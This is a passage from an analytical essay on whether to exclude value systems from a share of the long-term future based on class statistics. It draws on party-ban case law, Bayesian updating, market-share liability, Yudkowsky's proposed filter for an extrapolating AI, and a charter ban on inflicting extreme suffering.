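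The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously against Turkey in *United Communist Party of Turkey v. Turkey* (1998, reproduced on BAILII). The judges held that a party's name cannot in principle justify a step as drastic as dissolving it without other good reasons, and they found no "concrete evidence" that this party had chosen a threatening policy. Its program called for a "peaceful, democratic and fair solution" to the Kurdish problem. The judges considered the party clearly different from the German Communist Party, which West Germany had banned in 1956.

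American courts faced a different problem, because the texts of the American Communist Party did teach violent revolution. A federal court convicted John Noto, who had chaired the party in Erie County, New York, of belonging to an organization he knew advocated the violent overthrow of the government. Much of the evidence consisted of passages from the "communist classics." The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Noto v. United States* (1961), holding that teaching the moral necessity of violence "is not the same as preparing a group for violent action." The prosecution also needed evidence of a call to violence pervasive enough to attribute to the whole party and not just to "some narrow segment of it." Its evidence of such a call came almost entirely from around Rochester and Buffalo.

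*Scales v. United States*, which the court decided on the same day, concerned the same party's doctrine. There the court found the evidence sufficient, partly because the defendant was a high party official whose own statements and conduct showed what the party was advocating. The classic texts were the same in both cases, and the rulings differed because of what prosecutors could prove about people.

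But *Noto* sets too strict a standard for a forecast. Noto had once said that he would live to see a certain kind of reporter stood against a wall and shot. The court thought such remarks could not prove that the party was currently advocating revolution, but conceded that they might indicate "what could be expected from the Party" if it took power. That is what someone dividing the future wants to know. One angry remark by a county chairman is weak evidence about an international movement, but the decision-maker has no reason to ignore it.

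A violent text is better evidence about a value system when the people who hold that system treat the text as an instruction. Some religions, for example, preserve ancient laws that prescribe death for offenses their followers no longer punish. The decision-maker should find out who teaches the text, whether they teach it widely or only in one town, and whether anyone has acted on it.

### From the acts of members to the aims of a movement

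Any movement with millions of members will include people who say terrible things. Refah Partisi (the Welfare Party), an Islamist party with about four million members, became the largest party in Turkey's parliament in 1995. Neither its constitution nor the program of the coalition government it joined in 1996 proposed anything undemocratic. Turkey's Constitutional Court nevertheless dissolved it in 1998 because of what seven of its leading figures had said and done. One member of parliament had promised to "fight to the end to introduce sharia," and the chairman had asked whether the change they wanted would come peacefully or by bloodshed.

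In *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the party's dissolution. It looked beyond the party's official documents because parties with undemocratic aims had in the past hidden those aims until they were in power. It attributed the statements of the chairman and his two deputies to the party because of the offices they held. It also counted the statements of the other four speakers, who were members of parliament and a mayor, because voters had elected them on the party's platform and the party had not distanced itself from them. Refah had also put such speakers forward for important posts and sent one of the speeches to its local branches as training material.

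An atrocity by a few members is probably stronger evidence about a value system if the people with authority over its teaching ordered, rewarded or praised it than if they promptly condemned it. The conduct of ordinary followers may be less informative. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that some followers of fanatical movements merely conform to group pressure, and others are cynical opportunists.

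The method works best for organizations, but many value systems, such as utilitarianism, aren't organizations and have no one who can expel an adherent. For a doctrine without leaders, the decision-maker would have to find out how many of its adherents defend the conduct, and whether they defend it by appealing to the doctrine.

Germany is having a similar dispute about how far the conduct of part of a party reflects on the whole. Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026) explains that under the German constitution, a party is unconstitutional if its aims or its adherents' behavior show that it seeks to undermine or abolish the free democratic order. Several politicians want the Federal Constitutional Court to consider banning Alternative for Germany (AfD), a party that is at least partly far-right. As of early December 2026, none of the three bodies that can apply for a ban had done so.

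Courts have so far dealt only with the lesser question of how the intelligence services may classify the AfD. The party won interim proceedings in Cologne against its classification as a confirmed right-wing extremist party, and according to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Verwaltungsgericht Köln will über AfD-Einstufung verhandeln* (2026), the court plans to hear the full case from March 10, 2027. In Lower Saxony, a higher court provisionally upheld a stricter classification of the party's state branch. MiGAZIN's *AfD Niedersachsen* (2026) reports that the judges found sufficient evidence of a racist conception of the people, systematic hostility to Muslims and attacks on democracy and the rule of law.

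Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* describes a proposal by two senior politicians, Cem Özdemir and Boris Pistorius, to proceed against only the AfD's ethnic-nationalist wing, focusing on four eastern branches. If the branches differ, the party is a reference class, and judging a moderate branch by an extreme one would be a milder version of judging a party by its name. But the moderates' votes and money may still help the extremists gain power.

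### Separating the doctrine from its circumstances and leaders

The most direct evidence of what a value system's adherents would do with a share of the future is what they did when they last held power. But rulers also respond to war, poverty and rivals, so the decision-maker needs comparisons that separate the effects of the doctrine from the effects of those conditions.

One approach is to compare different doctrines in similar circumstances. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* treats the two Koreas as almost a natural experiment. Since the country split in the mid-20th century, South Koreans have become more than 20 times as wealthy as North Koreans and far freer. The essay presents fanaticism as only one of the causes. The two states also had different allies, and a single family has ruled the North throughout. But South Korea was also a dictatorship for much of the period,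 so dictatorship alone can't explain how badly the North turned out.

Another approach is to compare leaders who shared a doctrine. The Soviet Union remained a communist state after Stalin died in 1953, but political killing on his scale never returned. Part of what a reader might blame on communism was therefore probably due to Stalin. But communist regimes also killed enormous numbers of people in China and Cambodia, which Stalin's character can't explain. With so few cases, such comparisons give only a rough idea of how much the doctrine contributed.

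The victims' identities also help show whether a doctrine caused the killings. People who kill for a doctrine tend to kill those it condemns, while hunger and civil war kill people of all kinds. The Nazis murdered Jews whose labor their war economy needed, which is hard to explain without the Nazis' beliefs about Jews.

### Dissenters and people who leave

How a movement treats members who argue or leave is some of the best evidence available about a weak group, because even a movement that has never governed a country may have a great deal of power over its own members. This evidence can also help separate the effects of doctrine from those of circumstances. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* mentions that Stalin executed Trotskyists and that ISIS murdered other Muslims for insufficient piety. These victims shared much of their killers' worldview, so a quarrel with foreigners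 or unbelievers can't explain why they died.

A leader's jealousy might also explain the punishment. The doctrine is a more likely cause if its texts prescribe the punishment, distant branches impose it too, and it continues after the leader dies. By the same reasoning, one abbot's kindness doesn't show that his doctrine is tolerant.

Former members are the obvious witnesses, but those who speak up are not a random sample. People with a grievance have more reason to talk, while people who fear reprisals or still have family inside have more reason to keep quiet. The decision-maker should also try to reach people who left for ordinary reasons, such as marriage or a new job. If hardly anyone has left, the members may be happy, or they may be unable to leave.

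### Revisions and promises

Many fanatics are capable of reform, so a value system's past may be a poor guide to its present. But it is difficult to tell a real revision from a tactical one. Refah expelled three of the offending members of parliament, but only after the prosecutor had applied to dissolve the party. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the Turkish court's finding that Refah expelled them hoping to avoid dissolution, and gave the expulsions no weight.

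The timing was suspicious, but a decision-maker who dismissed every change made under pressure would give groups little reason to reform. Refah's lawyers complained that prosecutors had never given the party a warning that would have let it act sooner. A fairer procedure would be to warn the group first and then check whether the change lasted after the pressure eased. A revision is also stronger evidence about the doctrine if it comes from an authority the holders accept and they then behave differently. A new leader who privately ignores an old teaching has changed much less, because a successor can revive it.

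Kept agreements are direct evidence of whether others could safely share the future with a group, but they are good evidence only if the group could have gained by breaking them. Germany signed a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union in 1939 and invaded in 1941, when Hitler expected a quick victory. Until then, Germany's compliance revealed little about Nazi intentions. The breach can be attributed to Nazism and not just to an opportunity, because Hitler had argued in *Mein Kampf* for taking land from Russia. When a group keeps a promise it could have gained by breaking, its doctrine deserves some of the credit if its members regard promises to outsiders as binding and have kept them under several leaders.

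### How far *Refah* relied on type

The evidence about Refah's leaders established what kind of society the party wanted, but the European judges relied on a generalization to decide whether that kind of society was dangerous. They agreed with an earlier judgment in the case that sharia is "stable and invariable" and incompatible with the basic principles of democracy. They added that movements based on religious fundamentalism had taken power in other states and had been able to impose their model there.

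Judge Anatoly Kovler, who agreed with the outcome, objected to this part of the reasoning. He found some of the court's findings "unmodulated" and described sharia as the legal expression of a tradition more than a thousand years old, with excesses "like any other complex system." His criticism is fair, because evidence that a party wants sharia supports a ban only if the party's version of sharia would be undemocratic. The court spent much more effort on whether the party wanted sharia than on whether its version would be undemocratic. Even someone who carefully establishes what a group believes can misjudge what follows from that belief.

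Three of the seven judges who first heard the Refah case in Strasbourg thought the party's dissolution was disproportionate. In their dissent, which Lexploria reproduces, they noted that Refah was the fifteenth party the Turkish Constitutional Court had dissolved in recent times. That record might mean that Turkey had many dangerous parties, or that the court was too quick to judge parties dangerous.

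Later events didn't settle whether the forecast about Refah was right. Former Refah members, including Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, founded a new party that won the 2002 election and stayed in power for the next two decades. It did not introduce sharia, although many observers think it weakened Turkish democracy in other ways. But the ban itself may have persuaded these politicians to moderate their aims, and exclusion tends to remove the evidence that would show whether it was a mistake.

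### Updating on a record of peaceful rule

Evidence of this kind can be combined with a base rate. In the running example, 80 of the hundred systems lead to severe suffering, so the odds of harm are 4 to 1. Suppose that 5 percent of the harmful systems and 60 percent of the harmless ones have a record of peaceful rule. The likelihood ratio is then .05 / .60, or 1/12, and the new odds are

4 × 1/12 = 1/3,

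which is a probability of 25 percent. In whole numbers, four harmful systems and 12 harmless ones have such a record, so four out of 16 are harmful.

A system without a record of peaceful rule may have ruled violently or never ruled at all, so not every such system should be treated as more suspect. Suppose that 30 percent of each group never held power.

| History | Harmful systems | Harmless systems | Probability of grave harm |
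|---|---|---|---|
| Ruled peacefully | 4 | 12 | 25% |
| Ruled violently | 52 | 2 | 96% |
| Never ruled | 24 | 6 | 80% |

If the decision-maker combined the last two rows, a system that never had the chance to rule would seem 90 percent likely to cause grave harm. On these figures, its lack of a record is no evidence either way.

The update reverses the verdict at a threshold of 50 percent but not at 10 percent, where a peaceful system would need further evidence. Suppose that, among the systems that ruled peacefully, 15 percent of the harmful ones and 60 percent of the harmless ones also kept agreements that they could have gained from breaking. The odds that a system with both records is harmful then fall to 1 to 12, or about 8 percent.

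The result depends heavily on the 5 percent figure. If 20 percent of the harmful systems had a peaceful period in power, the probability after the first update would be 57 percent instead of 25 percent. Someone would have to estimate these rates from history, where peaceful periods are easy to overlook. They are also hard to define, because it is unclear how long a government must last and how little violence it must commit to count as peaceful.

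### Holders who behave well while they are weak

A peaceful record is much less reassuring if the people who hold the values couldn't have done harm. Refah spent about a year in government, and its lawyers argued that it could have introduced bills for Islamic law but had not. The European Court of Human Rights replied that it would have been unrealistic to expect such bills while Refah depended on a center-right partner. The judges were more worried about a January 1997 opinion poll suggesting that Refah might win 67 percent of the vote in about four years and govern alone.

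This reasoning is sensible, but it could leave a party no way to show that it is harmless, because even restraint in office would only show that it is waiting. A better approach is to use the likelihood ratio, which compares how often harmless and harmful groups behave well in the same position. Suppose that 90 percent of harmless groups and 75 percent of harmful ones behave peacefully while they are weak. Peaceful behavior then lowers the probability of harm from 80 percent to about 77 percent. Violence by a weak group is more informative. It occurs in 25 percent of harmful groups and 10 percent of harmless ones, so it raises the probability from 80 percent to about 91 percent.

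In 2017 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to ban the NPD, a small far-right party. The judges concluded that the party wanted to abolish the democratic order, but that there was too little sign that it could succeed. This is a good reason not to ban a party with hardly any voters, but it doesn't apply to value systems, because a share of the future would give their holders some of the power they now lack. The evidence about the NPD's aims would still be relevant, but not its current inability to achieve them.

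Tageblatt reported in December 2026 that Ulrich Siegmund, the AfD's candidate in Saxony-Anhalt, could become the party's first head of a state government. His conduct in office would be better evidence of the party's values than speeches, although federal law and the courts would still constrain him.

Collecting evidence about a group's private aims creates its own problems. Justice Hugo Black warned in his opinion in *Noto* that the government would need a permanent staff of informers to keep its evidence about the Communist Party up to date. An earlier attempt to ban the NPD collapsed in 2003 because the intelligence services had informants in the party's leadership, which made it unclear how much of the evidence reflected the party and how much the state.

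### Systems without a record

The United Communist Party of Turkey was dissolved before it had begun its activities. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that a party's program can conceal its real aims and should be checked against what the party does. Since this party had done nothing yet, the court accepted the program as sincere, as nothing in it suggested otherwise.

This was a reasonable presumption for a court reviewing a ban, because the government had to justify interfering with a political freedom. It is less obviously right when the decision-maker starts from a base rate of 80 percent. A peaceful program takes little effort to write, and harmful groups have good reason to write one. If 60 percent of harmful systems and 90 percent of harmless ones had such a program, reading it would lower the probability of harm only from 80 percent to about 73 percent.

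But new systems are rarely new in every respect. Their founders have usually belonged to other movements, whose members can describe how they behaved. A group of a few hundred people has rules for settling disputes and for letting members leave, and it may have run a school or a farm. It may also have publicly rejected the features that made related doctrines dangerous. Some of this evidence could be fairly strong, although people who are kind in a small community where everyone knows each other may not be kind when they govern strangers.

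If a system is so new that none of this evidence exists, the decision-maker has only the base rate and the text. The base rate is then less reliable than usual, because a doctrine unlike its predecessors is more likely to be an exception. This justifies less certainty about the 80 percent, but not a presumption that the system is harmless.

### Yudkowsky's test of unchecked power

Yudkowsky has proposed judging people by what they would do with unchecked power, whether or not they have ever had it. This is a fallback in his plan for an AI that follows people's extrapolated wishes, meaning what they would want if they knew more. The plan includes everyone at first. But however much they learned, 90 percent of people might still want a world in which they could create artificial people and hurt them. Arbital describes how the AI should handle this possibility.

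The AI first works out what everyone's extrapolated wishes would lead to. It then works out the extrapolated wishes of the people who contributed to the project, and uses them only to approve or reject the first result. If that result is rejected, the AI starts again with all living humans but discards any "extrapolated decision processes" that, with unilateral power, would neither bother to find out what others want nor care about their welfare. It checks the new result against the contributors' extrapolated wishes in the same way, and shuts down safely if that is rejected too.

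Yudkowsky also instructs the AI to delete any strategic thoughts about passing the check, so that nobody's extrapolated self behaves well just to pass. If the predictions were accurate, the check would separate people who are peaceful by conviction from those who are peaceful only because they are weak, whether or not they had a record and whichever type of value system they held. For example, it could keep a kind dissenter from a cruel movement and would exclude a cruel member of a gentle religion.

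Yudkowsky defends the filter as a kind of poetic justice. If acting unilaterally is acceptable, "why can't we unilaterally kick out the unilateral parts?" This is a good reply to someone who thinks the powerful may do as they like, but a weaker one to someone who sincerely condemns such behavior and would still give in to temptation. He could answer that extrapolation gives people more self-control, so few of them would still give in.

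The filter may also miss some of the most dangerous people. An inquisitor who tortures heretics to save their souls cares about their welfare, as he understands it. Extrapolation might or might not change his mind, as with other fanatics. Someone might also care about nearly everyone and still want the worst 1 percent of humanity to suffer forever, as some respondents in the six-country survey said they did. The wording doesn't make clear whether such a person counts as caring about others, which matters a great deal.

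The filter may also be too strict. Many ordinary people might behave badly if nobody could stop them, but a share of the future would not give them unlimited power, so excluding them would guard against a situation that may never arise. Yudkowsky limits this problem by using the filter only if the contributors' extrapolated wishes have already rejected the result that includes everyone.

For a human decision-maker, the main difficulty is that the test requires predictions nobody can yet check. Someone imagining what the holders of an unfamiliar doctrine would do with absolute power will probably think of what similar people have done, and so return to the class statistic. The closest real substitute is to look at how the holders have treated people over whom they had nearly unchecked power, such as prisoners, children in their schools or members of a remote settlement.

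## Proportionate shares and rules on conduct as alternatives to exclusion

Even a careful study of how a group treats its prisoners or children may leave the probability of grave harm at 40 or 60 percent, in which case any decision to exclude or include its value system has a large chance of being wrong. A decision-maker could instead give a doubtful value system a smaller share, or let every system keep its share but forbid certain uses of it. If either approach works, the decision-maker may not need to settle whether class statistics justify exclusion.

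### Market-share liability

The Supreme Court of California's decision in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) is a well-known legal precedent for dividing a loss by probability. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic estrogen that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. According to the complaint, the drug gave Sindell a malignant bladder tumor many years later. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and nobody could tell which one had made the pills her mother took. The trial court had dismissed the suit because a plaintiff must normally show who caused the injury.

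The higher court revived Sindell's suit by four votes to three. If she sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each would owe a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could show that it hadn't made the pills her mother took. One company had already escaped liability by proving that it didn't make DES until after Sindell was born. The majority argued that each company would pay for roughly the harm its own product had done. If every plaintiff could identify the maker, a company with a fifth of the market would pay all the damages in about a fifth of the cases. Under market-share liability it pays a fifth of the damages in every case, which comes to the same amount. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay even when it had probably played no part in the plaintiff's injury.

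In the Blue Bus case, this approach would make the company pay 80 percent of the damages. If its buses caused 80 out of a hundred such accidents, each costing $10,000, it would pay $800,000, exactly the cost of the accidents it caused. It would pay $1 million if courts always found against it, and nothing if they followed *Smith*. The parallel with DES is imperfect, because Sindell accused every maker of selling a dangerous drug, whereas a rival bus company with careful drivers would owe 20 percent for an accident it had nothing to do with.

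### A fifth of a share for each system

The counterpart for value systems is to cut each system's share by the base rate of harm in its class. In the running example, each of the hundred systems would lose 80 percent of its share and keep 20 percent. The class would lose 80 shares, the same number as if the decision-maker had excluded only the 80 harmful systems. But every system would get the wrong amount, either four-fifths of a share too little if it is harmless or one-fifth too much if it is harmful.

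If wrongly withholding a share is as bad as wrongly granting one, this compromise does worse than exclusion. Excluding all hundred systems wrongly withholds 20 shares. Giving each system 20 percent of a share wrongly withholds 16 shares (20 × .8) from the harmless systems and wrongly grants 16 (80 × .2) to the harmful ones, for a total of 32.

Kaye (1982), in *The Limits of the Preponderance of the Evidence Standard*, proved the general result for lawsuits. Suppose that a defendant is liable with a probability p above .5, and that the damages are D. Making the defendant pay in full has an expected error of (1 − p)D. If the defendant pays only pD, the payment is too small by (1 − p)D when the defendant is liable, and too large by pD when the defendant is not. The expected error is therefore

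p × (1 − p)D + (1 − p) × pD = 2p(1 − p)D.

This is larger than (1 − p)D because 2p is greater than 1. Shaviro similarly argued that finding against the Blue Bus company minimizes the risk of error.

Kaye's proof assumes that the law regards a dollar wrongly paid and a dollar wrongly withheld as equally bad. That is reasonable for most civil suits but doubtful for value systems. The totals for other ratios, again counting the smaller loss as one unit, are:

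| | Exclude all 100 | Give each a 20% share | Admit all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes equally bad | 20 | 32 | 80 |
| Wrongful exclusion nine times as bad | 180 | 160 | 80 |
| Wrongful inclusion nine times as bad | 20 | 160 | 720 |

The compromise isn't the best option in any row. If gains and harms are proportional to the size of a share, giving each system a one-fifth share produces four-fifths of the loss from excluding them all plus one-fifth of the loss from admitting them all. This is a weighted average of the two losses, so it can't be lower than both, whatever the numbers are.

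Proportionate shares spread the errors more evenly than exclusion, which puts them all on the 20 harmless systems. Half of the error is now in shares wrongly withheld and half in shares wrongly granted. Every harmless group keeps a share, and so does any group that has the best moral view. Classes with base rates of 49 and 51 percent also get nearly the same treatment, instead of falling on opposite sides of a threshold.

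A lottery that admitted 20 of the hundred systems at random would produce the same expected error of 32, because on average it would exclude 16 harmless systems and admit 16 harmful ones. Kaye considered a similar gamble for a worker whose job had probably caused their cancer, and noted that a worker who dislikes risk would prefer a fixed partial payment. Holders of a harmless value system might likewise prefer a guaranteed fifth of a share to a one-in-five chance of a whole one.

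### Incentives under proportionate shares

Partial payments can also give people better reasons to take care. Lavie's *Stepwise Liability* gives the example of a wrongdoer whose responsibility is always about 40 percent probable, and who therefore never pays under an all-or-nothing rule. *All-or-Nothing, or Something* (Pelled 2021) finds that proportional liability gives better incentives when the court and both parties share the same uncertainty. If both parties know the facts but can't verify them in court, an all-or-nothing rule is better, because it rewards the more convincing story, and the truth is usually easier to prove. When only one party knows the facts, either rule may be better. A group that conceals its aims has such private knowledge, so Pelled's analysis doesn't clearly favor giving it a partial share.

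A bigger problem with applying these arguments to value systems is that a class's base rate depends on what all its members do, whereas a drug company's market share depends on its own sales. If one of the 80 harmful systems reforms, every system's share rises by one percentage point, so the group that reformed gets only a hundredth of the total gain.

Lavie's proposal suggests a way around this. A plaintiff would earn a growing share of the damages with each stage of the lawsuit they survived, for example 20 percent for surviving an early motion to dismiss and 35 percent for surviving the court's review of the evidence before trial. Similarly, a value system could start with a small share and earn more through its own record. But the decision-maker would have to hold the remaining resources in reserve, perhaps for centuries, and a patient group might behave well only until it had received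 them all.

### How much harm a small share can do

The calculations so far assume that a fifth of a share does a fifth of the harm. The compromise looks better if large shares are disproportionately dangerous, perhaps because they would let a group dominate its neighbors. Suppose that harm grows with the square of the share, so a 20 percent share does only 4 percent of the harm of a full share. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the total loss is 16 + 80 × .04, or 19.2, slightly less than the 20 from excluding every system.

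The opposite seems more likely for deliberate cruelty. A group that wants to make its enemies suffer forever may need only a tiny part of the resources it controls. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that advanced technology could let fanatics do this with relatively few resources. The essay also quotes a 2018 suggestion by the philosopher William MacAskill to divide the universe equally among ten billion people, though he now seems less hopeful about it. Each person might get a thousand galaxies, so cutting a would-be torturer's share by 80 percent would still leave 200.

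The risk of giving fanatics a share depends on whether the share consists of territory or votes. The essay argues that broad sovereignty could give fanatics unchecked power within their own domains, whereas joint decisions would probably block the worst outcomes as long as fanatics were a minority. Suppose the hundred systems make decisions together with 900 harmless ones. If every system has a full vote, the 80 harmful systems among the hundred have 8 percent of the total. If each of the hundred has only a fifth of a vote, the harmful ones have about 1.7 percent. They could still trade their votes for harmful concessions, and if decisions required very large majorities, even a small bloc might be able to veto outcomes good for almost everyone else.

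### A ban on inflicting extreme suffering

A group can take part in decisions without being free to do whatever it likes. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that a founding charter for the long-term future should include universal laws against deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being, and calls this plausibly the most important provision such a charter could contain. Because the ban would apply to everyone, the decision-maker wouldn't have to predict which systems would break it, and the 20 harmless systems in the running example could keep their full shares.

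The ban would still restrict some systems much more than others. It wouldn't affect a religion that leaves punishment to God, but a movement whose main aim is to create hell for unbelievers would lose what it most wanted, even if it kept its territory and its votes. For that movement, the effect is close to exclusion, but it depends on what the movement wants to do, whatever class it belongs to. Members who don't care about punishing anyone could still use their part of the share for other purposes.

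Some harmful systems would lose very little under a ban on deliberately inflicting extreme suffering. A regime could kill its enemies painlessly, or leave millions of people hungry through indifference, without breaking it. Suppose that 50 of the 80 harmful systems cause suffering deliberately and the other 30 cause it through neglect. Even a perfectly enforced ban would leave those 30 free to act. If leaving a harmful system free is as bad as excluding a harmless one, this is worse than wrongly excluding the 20 harmless systems. The charter would therefore need further rules, such as a ban on killing and a duty to relieve severe deprivation.

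### Agreeing on what counts as suffering

Almost every word of the ban needs a definition, including "deliberately". Factory farmers may not want animals to suffer, but they knowingly cause suffering to produce cheap meat. The ban permits this if "deliberately" covers only suffering that someone wants for its own sake. If the word also covers suffering that someone knowingly causes as a means to something else, the ban affects many value systems that nobody considers fanatical.

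The word "involuntary" is also hard to apply. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a possible future in which fanatics treat suffering as purifying and impose it on their own members. Some members might sincerely agree to it, having never heard any other view. A ban would not protect them if their consent counted, but a ban that applied regardless of consent might also forbid a monk's voluntary fast if it became painful enough.

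The essay's charter would probably also forbid acts that are extremely bad from other moral perspectives, such as gratuitously burning holy books, unless there were very strong reasons to allow them. This rule might persuade more groups to accept the charter, but it would be hard to limit. The essay mentions a strict religious study group in Saudi Arabia that banned watching *The Smurfs*. If a group's sincere horror were enough to make an act illegal, the most easily offended participants would decide what everyone else could do. A ban on inflicting suffering is easier to defend because it protects the victim from pain, whatever onlookers believe.

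### Detection and enforcement

Laws against cruelty often depend on victims or witnesses who complain. Forethought points out that oppressed groups helped bring about past moral progress by protesting, striking and organizing, which chickens can't do. People may also be able to design digital minds that never complain about their servitude and even enjoy it. Servitude that a mind really enjoys might be wrong without violating a ban on suffering. But someone could build a mind that suffers and can't say so, and inspectors would need a way to tell it apart from one that enjoys its servitude.

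Distance makes detection even harder. Light from the Andromeda galaxy takes about 2.5 million years to reach Earth, so a court here would learn of a crime there far too late to help the victims. Every inhabited region would need its own inspectors, with enough power to stop any crimes they found. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* presents the ban as an extension of existing human rights law but concedes that this law is enforced very imperfectly today, and it leaves enforcement across intergalactic space to future work.

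How effective a ban must be depends on the share of harmful systems in the class and on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let e be the fraction of the harm that the ban prevents, and suppose that the ban does not burden harmless systems. Admitting the hundred systems under the ban has an expected loss of 80 × (1 − e) × L_in, and excluding them has an expected loss of 20 × L_ex. If the two mistakes are equally bad, admission is better once the ban prevents more than 75 percent of the harm. If a wrongful inclusion is nine times as bad as a wrongful exclusion, the ban must prevent more than 97 percent. With the same nine-to-one ratio but only 20 harmful systems in a hundred, preventing 56 percent would be enough.

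So a rule on conduct can make a verdict on the value system unnecessary when the rule covers the main harms and inspectors can stop violations early. The decision-maker can then act based on what each group does, and take away the share of any group that breaks the rule. If enforcement is weaker, the base rate matters again, most of all for the classes with the highest rates. A single value of e may also be too optimistic for those classes, because groups determined to cause suffering will try hardest to hide it.

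Inspectors with limited time could use class statistics to help them choose whom to watch. A harmless group in a dangerous class would face more inspections than other groups, but it would keep its share, so the burden would be much smaller than exclusion. This use of statistics resembles using courier profiles to guide investigations but not to convict.

The decision-maker would still need to judge value systems when choosing who writes and enforces the rules. An inspectorate strong enough to stop any participant could also impose its own aims on all of them, and inspectors who approved of torturing heretics would do more harm than good. But a harmless group barred from serving as inspectors loses fairly little, and far less than one denied any share of the future. Since wrongly trusting a group with this role could be disastrous, the threshold for excluding it from the role should be low,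 and a class statistic could be enough to meet it.
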